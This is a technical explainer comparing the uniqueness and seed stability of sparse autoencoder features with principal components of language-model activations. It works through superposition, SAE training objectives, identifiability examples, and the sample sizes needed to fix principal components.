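# Uniqueness and seed stability of sparse autoencoder features compared with principal components of language-model activations

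## Activation vectors, principal components and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both break the internal activity of a language model into simpler parts. PCA, a statistical technique from 1901, returns a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Its list of directions is usually far longer and has no order, and the directions can be at any angle to one another. PCA run twice on the same data gives the same directions, unless the data vary equally along two of them. Two SAEs that start from different random numbers generally learn partly different directions, even when their training is otherwise identical.

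### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each of the model's layers takes that vector as input and adds its own output to it. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after the sixth layer. The architecture fixes the vector's length, $d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses residual streams of length 512 and 1,024, from two small models. Each token gives one point in $d$-dimensional space, so running a few million tokens through the model produces a cloud of a few million points.

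The individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor starting point for analysis because the residual stream has no "privileged basis" (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). If we multiply its vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that read them, the coordinates change but the model behaves exactly as before.

Researchers therefore look for directions. Some of the early evidence for them comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another royalty. Directions are also convenient for computation, because a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can detect what is represented along a fixed direction in a single step. The assumption that models represent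 meaningful variables as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

Those variables are usually called features, but the word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any. In a stricter sense, a true feature is a variable that the model represents and uses in its computation, regardless of how a researcher looks for it.

### Principal components

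Take $N$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\mu$. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is a $d \times d$ matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate. Every other entry measures how two coordinates vary together. The variance along any unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$.

An eigenvector of $C$ is a vector $v$ that $C$ scales without turning, so that $Cv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $v$ has length one, then $v^\top C v = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along $v$.

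The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on for all $d$ dimensions. Because $C$ is symmetric, these components are its eigenvectors, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

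The vector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has eigenvalue 8 and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ has eigenvalue 2, so PC1 is the diagonal along which both coordinates rise together. Keeping only PC1 loses 2 of the total variance of 10, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU, the squared reconstruction error divided by total variance) is 0.2. No other line through the mean gives a lower FVU. In general, the first $k$ components give the smallest squared error of any linear reconstruction from $k$ directions.

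The eigenvalue gap in the example is $8-2=6$. If the two eigenvalues were equal, any two perpendicular axes in the plane would be valid principal components. PCA leaves a choice beyond the sign of each vector only when eigenvalues are equal.

### Superposition

PCA can return at most $d$ directions, which is a serious restriction if a model has more features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do have more, and they store the extra features along directions that are not orthogonal. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $d$. Reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because overlapping features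 are then seldom active together.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first feature is on, −1 that the second is on, and 0 that neither is. This reading fails only when both are on, which also gives 0 and happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ this is one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half of that variance, however small $p$ is.

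Given the same number $h$, PCA finds one axis with two features on opposite halves. Comparisons with SAEs have to allow for this. *ICA Lens* (2026), which uses PCA as a baseline, splits each component into a positive and a negative side before scoring.

Their example places three non-negative features along directions 120° apart in a plane. A simple nonlinear decoder can recover the features exactly if only one is active at a time. PCA's two axes are perpendicular, so they can line up with at most one of the three directions.

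Networks, or at least small ones, can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as PCA might. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version with twenty features and five dimensions, a linear network learned only the five most important features, regardless of sparsity.

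The data were synthetic, with features known in advance, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Evidence from trained language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues review a study of Pythia, a family of open language models, in which the summed activations of three neurons singled out one compound word almost perfectly, although such neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. The researchers interpreted this pattern as superposition but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

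### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the natural model of an activation is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$ over many unknown directions $g_j$, with nearly all of the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero. Recovering the directions from the activations alone is called sparse dictionary learning, a problem statisticians and neuroscientists have worked on since the 1990s. An SAE solves it approximately, using little enough compute to run on very large amounts of data.

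An SAE has two parts. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The list $z$ is the code, and each of its $n$ entries is the value of one latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is zero unless the activation extends far enough in the direction of its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction, which the SAE multiplies by the latent's value and adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions together make up the dictionary.

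Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the nonnegative latent values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE with $2d$ latents could copy every activation perfectly by assigning two latents to each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. With it, activating a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values in $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

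The L1 penalty has a side effect, which a single latent is enough to show. Suppose an activation extends a distance $a$ along the latent's unit direction. The value that minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$ (or zero, if that is negative), so the SAE underestimates every latent it uses. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero:

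$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big).$$

The loss of a TopK SAE is the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to reach it. In tests on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4, TopK SAEs also reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents.

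Dictionaries of this kind have become very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of 0.35 or less). Many latents were easy to interpret; the best known responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

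### The hope of a complete list

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace to Elhage and colleagues the hope that one could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", rather than just find some readable directions. A full list might make it possible to check a claim like "this model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Elhage and colleagues assumed something similar from the start when they remarked that features seem identifiable. In their example, "cat" and "car" are features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, even though both pairs span the same plane.

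Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's units are features of the model, and neither does a wider dictionary, which only supplies more candidates. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents and $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space densely with directions, but would reveal no structure. Templeton and colleagues concede that their list of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to test whether it captures what the model computes. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent" for the units of an SAE because of this uncertainty.

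Researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs since 2024. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. They defend SAEs as a way to find concepts that nobody had specified. An unstable list of features is probably less of a problem for this more modest use than for a safety check, since a researcher looking for new hypotheses can accept a list that misses some.

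### How the two methods differ, and how to compare two runs

Sparse autoencoders and PCA are more closely related than their results suggest. Peng and colleagues note that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder can do no better than PCA. The differences come from the sparse autoencoder's nonlinear encoder, its sparsity requirement and its larger number of directions.

| | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
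| Number of directions | At most $d$ | $n$, chosen by the researcher and usually many times $d$ |
| Angles between directions | All perpendicular | Any |
| Order | By variance, largest first | None |
| Coding of an activation | Linear; positive or negative values, most of them non-zero | Nonlinear; values of zero or above, nearly all of them zero |
| Reconstruction | Exact with all $d$ components | Approximate |
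| Method of solution | Closed form: eigenvectors of $C$ | Gradient descent on a non-convex loss from a random start |

A non-convex loss can have many local minima, and the random starting weights influence which one a training run reaches. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAE runs to this.

Measuring such disagreement takes a way to compare two directions. The usual one is cosine similarity,

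$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In high dimensions, chance produces values close to zero. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in size.

Principal components are easy to compare. We match PC1 with PC1 and PC2 with PC2, and ignore the sign because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same axis. SAE latents have no particular order, and applying the same shuffle to the encoder and decoder doesn't change the function the SAE computes. Suppose one run has the decoder directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another has $(0.10, 0.995)$ and $(0.98, 0.20)$. Compared position by position, they have similarities of 0.10 and 0.20 and appear unrelated. If we swap the order of the second run's directions, the similarities become 0.98 and 0.995.

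Researchers therefore match the latents before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is far above chance, but two latents that meet it can still point in noticeably different directions, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Other studies instead take each latent's nearest neighbour in the other run, so several latents can have the same partner. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the two procedures gave nearly the same fraction of shared latents.

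## Whether a decomposition is unique, reproducible or true

A poor match between two SAE runs can have several causes, and a good match does not show that the shared directions are features of the model. It helps to ask three separate questions about any decomposition:

1. Is it unique? Does the objective have a single best solution for this data distribution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents?
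2. Is it reproducible? Does the procedure return that solution from a finite sample and from any random seed?
3. Is it true? Do the directions correspond to variables that the model represents and uses?

Whether a decomposition is unique is a mathematical question, which a proof can settle for a simple distribution. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) addresses uniqueness before proving that a training algorithm recovers the true features, because such a claim would mean little if the data did not determine them. Whether a decomposition is reproducible also depends on the sample and the training algorithm. Showing that it is true requires evidence about the model's computation, which activations alone do not provide.

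Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They call a representation statistically identifiable if all the best solutions match one another, and structurally identifiable if those solutions also match the hidden variables that generated the data.

### Two examples in the plane

Example A has three features, with directions 120° apart:

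$$g_1 = (0,\,1), \qquad g_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right), \qquad g_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right).$$

For each token exactly one feature is active, with value 1, and each has probability one third. The data are therefore just three points, with mean zero and covariance

$$C = \frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i g_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

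The variance is one half in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes, and any single component leaves half of the variance unexplained. Software given this matrix will still return a pair of axes, probably the same pair every time, so identical output across runs does not prove that a solution is unique.

Sparse coding does better here. If we ask for three unit directions and allow each point one non-negative coefficient, zero error requires a direction through each of the three points, so the only solution is $g_1, g_2, g_3$ in some order. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share their weights. The best solution is unique and recovers the features if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, no two feature directions have a positive inner product, and the features are so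 sparse that two are almost never active together.

Small changes reverse both results. If $g_1$ is active half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the variance becomes 0.5625 vertically and 0.375 horizontally, so PCA has a unique solution. PC1 lies along $g_1$, but PC2 is horizontal, 30° away from the nearest feature. If we instead keep the original data and allow two active coefficients, sparse coding no longer has a unique solution. The opposite directions $-g_1, -g_2, -g_3$ also reconstruct every point exactly, since $g_1 = (-g_2) + (-g_3)$ and likewise for the others. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ can compute this code, and each of its latents is active exactly when the corresponding feature is absent.

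Cui and colleagues use the same three directions to show that an SAE with the correct dictionary can return the wrong feature values when several features are active. When the true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No encoder could recover the true values from this activation alone, because the three directions sum to zero and so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation.

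Example B is Gaussian data with variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. The eigenvalue gap is 3, so PCA fixes the axes. Now take a dictionary of four directions, $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are any two perpendicular unit vectors. Every point satisfies

$$x = (u^\top x)\,u + (v^\top x)\,v .$$

If $u^\top x$ is negative, the latent for $-u$ is active instead of the latent for $u$, and the same holds for $v$. Two non-negative latents therefore reconstruct any point exactly, however we rotate $u$ and $v$ together. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ minimises only reconstruction error, which is zero at every angle, so the TopK rule does not determine the rotation.

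An L1 penalty can. Its average is proportional to $\mathbb{E}|u^\top x| + \mathbb{E}|v^\top x|$, and the mean absolute value of a centred Gaussian variable is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. It is therefore enough to compare $\sigma_u + \sigma_v$, the sum of the standard deviations along the two directions. If $u$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal axis,

$$(\sigma_u + \sigma_v)^2 = 5 + 2\sqrt{4 + 9\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta}\,.$$

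The sum is smallest on the principal axes, where it is $2 + 1 = 3$, and largest at 45°, where it is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Among perpendicular pairs, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest on the principal axes, but only about 5% lower than at 45°.

An SAE's directions don't have to be perpendicular, however, and without that condition the tie returns. For example, an SAE could use two unit directions about 35.3° to either side of the horizontal axis, together with their opposites. The coefficients along the two directions each have a standard deviation of 1.5, and these again sum to 3.

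In example A, sparse coding has a unique solution and PCA does not. In example B, PCA has a unique solution and sparse coding does not. Uniqueness depends on both the objective and the data distribution, so "PCA is unique" and "SAEs are not unique" are incomplete statements. The definition from Nelson, Fumero and colleagues likewise applies to a combination of data distribution, parameter space, loss function and the rule that turns parameters into a representation, rather than to a method alone.

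### Identifiability of a sparse autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt the idea to SAEs. Suppose two SAEs train independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. Let $f$ and $f'$ be their encoders, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some signed permutation matrix $\Pi$ gives

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \varepsilon_D .$$

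A signed permutation reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition requires both runs to return approximately the same dictionary and codes under a single matching of the latents. It sets no value for the tolerances $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_D$, so it is a weak requirement unless they are small. Sign flips are harmless if codes can be negative, but in an ordinary ReLU or TopK SAE, latents with directions $d$ and $-d$ respond to opposite activations, so only the reordering is trivial.

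The condition on the codes is needed because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with two different pairs of directions in one plane. An encoder can represent any point in that plane with either pair and get the same reconstruction. A dictionary that held two rotated copies of the four directions in example B would have the same problem.

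The definition applies to the solutions that training finds as well as to theoretical optima. An SAE can fail to meet it even if its objective has a unique optimum, because two training runs may end at different solutions.

### Why runs disagree

Example B shows the simplest cause of disagreement, a tie between optima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equations for zero loss do not determine the weights when an SAE has more latents than there are features. In a synthetic test with four known feature directions, the loss was almost zero although the learned directions matched none of the four. Tied optima have equal losses, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one of them, and neither more data nor longer training will help choose between them.

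Runs can also stop at local optima. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The best solution assigns one latent to each feature and has zero loss. But if the first latent responds equally to both features and has decoder weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the second is dead, each feature contributes a squared error of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. The total loss is 1, and no small change to the weights lowers this total.

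Tang and colleagues prove that similar points where training can get stuck exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent covers several features. At these "partial minima", the encoder is the best one for the given decoder and vice versa. This condition is weaker than being a local minimum, so training may still escape from some of them. Their test on a real model suggests that SAEs do get stuck. For an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, restarting the dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. Local optima, unlike ties, usually lead to different losses across runs.

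Finite data are a third cause, because even if the distribution has one best solution, every sample has a slightly different one. For sparse dictionaries, *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that guarantees uniqueness from a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active at once. With 16 latents and $k=3$ this comes to 940,800. With 16,384 latents and $k=32$ it is about $10^{200}$, more than any dataset could supply. Easy cases need far fewer activations than the theorem requires. In the paper's synthetic test with 16 features and $k=3$, a TopK SAE trained on 50,000 points matched the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

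Measuring sampling error requires comparing runs on separate samples, because runs that differ only in seed share the peculiarities of a single dataset.

Finally, the objective may rest on a wrong assumption about the data. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), every SAE architecture implies an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the activations, and an SAE can only isolate concepts that fit it. A simple example is the assumed number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that also averaged 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. One that averaged 18 learned many correct latents and some that mixed features, and one that averaged 5 had no clean latents.

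Allowing an SAE too many active latents can create ties, as in example A with $k=2$. Allowing too few can leave it in a local optimum, and it may not recover even if the number is corrected later in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an average of 2 active latents and gradually raised this to the correct 11, but it still ended with many wrong latents. Another SAE, which started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, learned the correct features.

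### What agreement between runs can show

Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering a ground truth. If two latents each lie within 10° of the same true direction, they must lie within 20° of each other, by the triangle inequality. Two runs whose matched latents are more than 20° apart therefore cannot both be accurate to 10°. Disagreement can thus show that at least one run is inaccurate, even in real language models, whose true features nobody knows.

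The argument applies only to latents that are supposed to represent a true feature, and an SAE may have others. In example A, a fourth latent would have nothing left to explain and could point anywhere. Song and colleagues tested surplus latents using 160 latents and 80 true features. The 80 latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between runs, taken over all 160 latents, was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the surplus latents, because several can match the same feature about equally well and different runs settle on different ones. A whole dictionary can therefore have low similarity between runs even if it recovers the true features well.

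Song and colleagues recommend using agreement between runs to estimate how well an SAE recovers the true features when those features are unknown. In their synthetic test with 16 features, agreement and recovery rose together during training and ended at similar values. This result is encouraging, but they had given the SAE the correct number of latents and the correct $k$, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

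Agreement between runs does not show that a decomposition is true, because every run can make the same mistake. In the modified version of example A, where $g_1$ is active half of the time, PCA returns the same horizontal PC2 from any large enough sample, but no feature points in that direction. SAEs can have the same problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the true dictionary of their 50 features to 5 active latents on average. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents, so the wrong dictionary scored better on the training objective.

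Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the others. They started the SAE at the exact true dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature they were correlated with. They prove that when the number of active latents is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the training loss. Because the loss favors mixing correlated features whatever the seed, the runs may well agree with one another, and training more of them would not expose the error.

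## When principal components are unique and how many samples fix them

The uniqueness of PCA follows from an argument about symmetric matrices, but that argument applies to one given matrix, and researchers only have the covariance matrix of a sample. Whether a second sample would give the same components depends on how many activations it contains and how far apart the eigenvalues are.

### Distinct and repeated eigenvalues

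Suppose $C$ is symmetric, and $v$ and $w$ are eigenvectors with different eigenvalues $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Then

$$\lambda\, v^\top w = (Cv)^\top w = v^\top (Cw) = \mu\, v^\top w ,$$

so $(\lambda-\mu)\,v^\top w = 0$, and $v$ and $w$ must be perpendicular.

By the spectral theorem, a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has $d$ perpendicular unit eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$. Let $v$ be any unit eigenvector. It is perpendicular to every $u_j$ whose eigenvalue differs from its own, but it cannot be perpendicular to all of them because they span the space. If the $d$ eigenvalues are distinct, $v$ therefore shares an eigenvalue with exactly one $u_i$ and is perpendicular to the rest, so $v = u_i$ or $v = -u_i$.

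If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same eigenvalue $\lambda$, the argument no longer separates them. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$C(a u_1 + b u_2) = \lambda\,(a u_1 + b u_2),$$

so every direction in their plane is an eigenvector. Take a covariance matrix with variances 5, 2 and 2 along three axes. PC1 is fixed, but any two perpendicular directions in the remaining plane can serve as PC2 and PC3, and each such pair accounts for the same total variance of 4. The plane itself is unique, and so is the matrix $P = u_2u_2^\top + u_3u_3^\top$ that projects activations onto it, since rotating the pair leaves $P$ unchanged.

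Using too few activations produces exact ties between eigenvalues. The covariance matrix of 500 activations of length 1,024 has at least 525 eigenvalues equal to zero, and the corresponding components are arbitrary. With more activations than dimensions, the sample eigenvalues almost always differ, even if the true ones are equal. For example, if 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates all have variance 1, the eigenvalues from a sample of 10,000 points run from about 0.47 to 1.73. PCA then ranks components with clearly different sample variances, but sampling noise alone determines their order. A smoothly falling sample spectrum is therefore poor evidence that the components are real.

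### Nearly equal eigenvalues

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the full distribution, $\hat C$ the covariance matrix of a sample of $N$ activations, and $E = \hat C - C$ the error.

In two dimensions the effect of an error is easy to calculate. If the variances are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and the sample shows a spurious covariance $e$ between the two axes, the components turn by an angle $\theta$ with

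$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

An error of $e = 0.002$ turns the principal components by 0.04° when the variances are 4 and 1, but by 11° when they are 1.01 and 1.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, extends this to any number of dimensions. Its usual form involves gaps between true and sample eigenvalues, which is awkward because the sample eigenvalues are themselves random. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the true ones. If $v_j$ is the true component and $\hat v_j$ the sample component of the same rank, then

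$$\sin\angle(\hat v_j, v_j) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\hat C - C\|_{\mathrm{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\; \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The left side is the sine of the angle between the two axes, ignoring sign. In the numerator, $\|\hat C - C\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the operator norm of the error. For covariance matrices, this is the largest error in the sample variance along any unit direction. The denominator is the eigenvalue gap, the distance from $\lambda_j$ to its nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. In the example with variances 1.01 and 1, the bound on the sine is $2 \times 0.002/0.01 = 0.4$, which corresponds to an angle of about 24°. The true angle is 11°.

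The factor of 2 is needed because the bound uses only true eigenvalues, and Yu and colleagues show that no smaller constant would work. Suppose the true variances are 3 and 1, but the sample gives slightly less than 2 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The operator norm of the error is just over half the gap of 2, yet the sample PC1 is perpendicular to the true one.

### The sampling error of a single component

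Davis–Kahan covers the worst possible error of a given size. Random sampling produces errors with more structure, and for these there is a sharper formula, which goes back to T. W. Anderson's 1963 work on Gaussian samples. Write $a_i$ for the coordinate of a centred activation along $u_i$. The spurious covariance between directions $i$ and $j$ is the sample average of the product $a_i a_j$. For Gaussian data, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are independent with variances $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, so this average has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i\lambda_j/N$. To first order, it tilts the sample component $\hat u_i$ towards $u_j$ by the covariance divided by $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$. The expected squared leakage is therefore

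$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat u_i^\top u_j)^2 \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{N(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}.$$

Summing this over all $j \neq i$ gives the squared sine of the total angular error. In *Relative perturbation bounds with applications to empirical covariance operators*, Jirak and Wahl (2018) prove a bound of the same form without assuming Gaussian data, but it has an extra factor of $\log N$ and an unspecified constant.

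For data with variances 4 and 1, as in example B, the squared leakage is $0.44/N$, and 400 samples fix PC1 to about 2°. If the variances were 4 and 3.9, the squared leakage would be $1560/N$, and the same accuracy would take 1.4 million samples.

A spectrum with many components is more realistic. Let $\lambda_i = 1/i$, so that PC10 has a tenth of the variance of PC1 and PC100 a hundredth. The terms simplify to

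$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{ij}{(i-j)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{i^2}{N}\cdot 2\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{3}\,\frac{i^2}{N},$$

provided $i$ is not very small and the space has many more than $i$ dimensions. The square root is about $1.8\,i/\sqrt N$ radians. The error grows in proportion to rank because the gap between neighbours, $1/i - 1/(i+1)$, shrinks faster than the eigenvalues themselves. About 61% of the squared leakage goes to the two adjacent components.

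| Component | Typical error, $N = 10^4$ | Typical error, $N = 10^6$ | Samples needed for 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC10 | 10° | 1° | 43,000 |
| PC30 | about 31° | 3° | 390,000 |
| PC100 | formula fails | 10° | 4.3 million |
| PC300 | formula fails | about 31° | 39 million |

The formula assumes small angles, so the entries of 31° are rough. With a million samples, the squared sine it predicts exceeds 1, which is impossible, at about PC550. The theorems' guarantees stop at lower ranks. For slowly falling spectra of this kind, Jirak and Wahl guarantee accurate results for components whose rank satisfies $j\log j \le \sqrt{N/\log N}$, up to a constant. With the constant set to 1, this reaches about PC64. *On the perturbation series for eigenvalues and eigenprojections* (Wahl, 2019) uses a weaker condition, which for this spectrum in 1,000 dimensions holds up to about PC260, again with the constant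 set to 1. Wahl conjectures that beyond this range there may be no proper way to match sample eigenvalues and components to the true ones. If so, "PC400" would be a position in a sorted list, and a new sample would put a different mixture of directions there.

Two independent sets of samples each have their own error, so their estimates of PC100 differ by about 15°, a cosine similarity of 0.97. With the threshold used for SAE latents, which counts a latent as shared if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, a million independent samples would reproduce roughly the first 300 components.

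Davis–Kahan gives far weaker guarantees for the same data. The sampling error in the largest eigenvalue is typically 0.0014, and the operator norm of the covariance error must be at least that large. From PC19 on, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore allows any angle, while the formula predicts an error of about 2° for PC19. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the full error falls between PC19 and PC20, but the spurious covariance between those two is typically 28 times smaller.

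### Spectra measured in language models

Real spectra can fall faster or slower than $1/i$. If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, the gap is about $\alpha/i$ times the eigenvalue, and the angular error becomes $1.8\,i/(\alpha\sqrt N)$. A flatter spectrum has a smaller $\alpha$, so its components are less stable. The slope near rank $i$ affects the error most because most leakage goes to nearby ranks.

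*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) measured the spectra of centred activations in language models of 12, 36 and 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters. The slope was fitted between ranks 100 and 200 in the smallest models and at higher ranks in the larger ones. The plots show exponents of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 early in training. With a million independent samples, the formula puts PC200 about 21° from its true direction at an exponent of 1 and about 35° at 0.6, though it is unreliable at angles as large as 35°.

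*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports steeper spectra, with exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3, which would reduce the error of PC100 from 10° to between 8° and 9°. The exponents increased with layer depth and decreased during training. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained with different batch sizes can reach the same loss with clearly different spectra, whereas changing the seed made much less difference. Language models therefore have no single exponent, but a $1/i$ spectrum lies within the measured range.

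Steep spectra also concentrate the variance in the components that need the fewest samples to estimate. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), a study of feed-forward layers, calculates from artificial power-law spectra that fewer than 10% of the directions hold 80% of the variance when the exponent is above about 1.2. In the $1/i$ example with 1,000 dimensions, the first 100 components hold 69%. Instability at high ranks therefore affects most of the components but only a minority of the variance.

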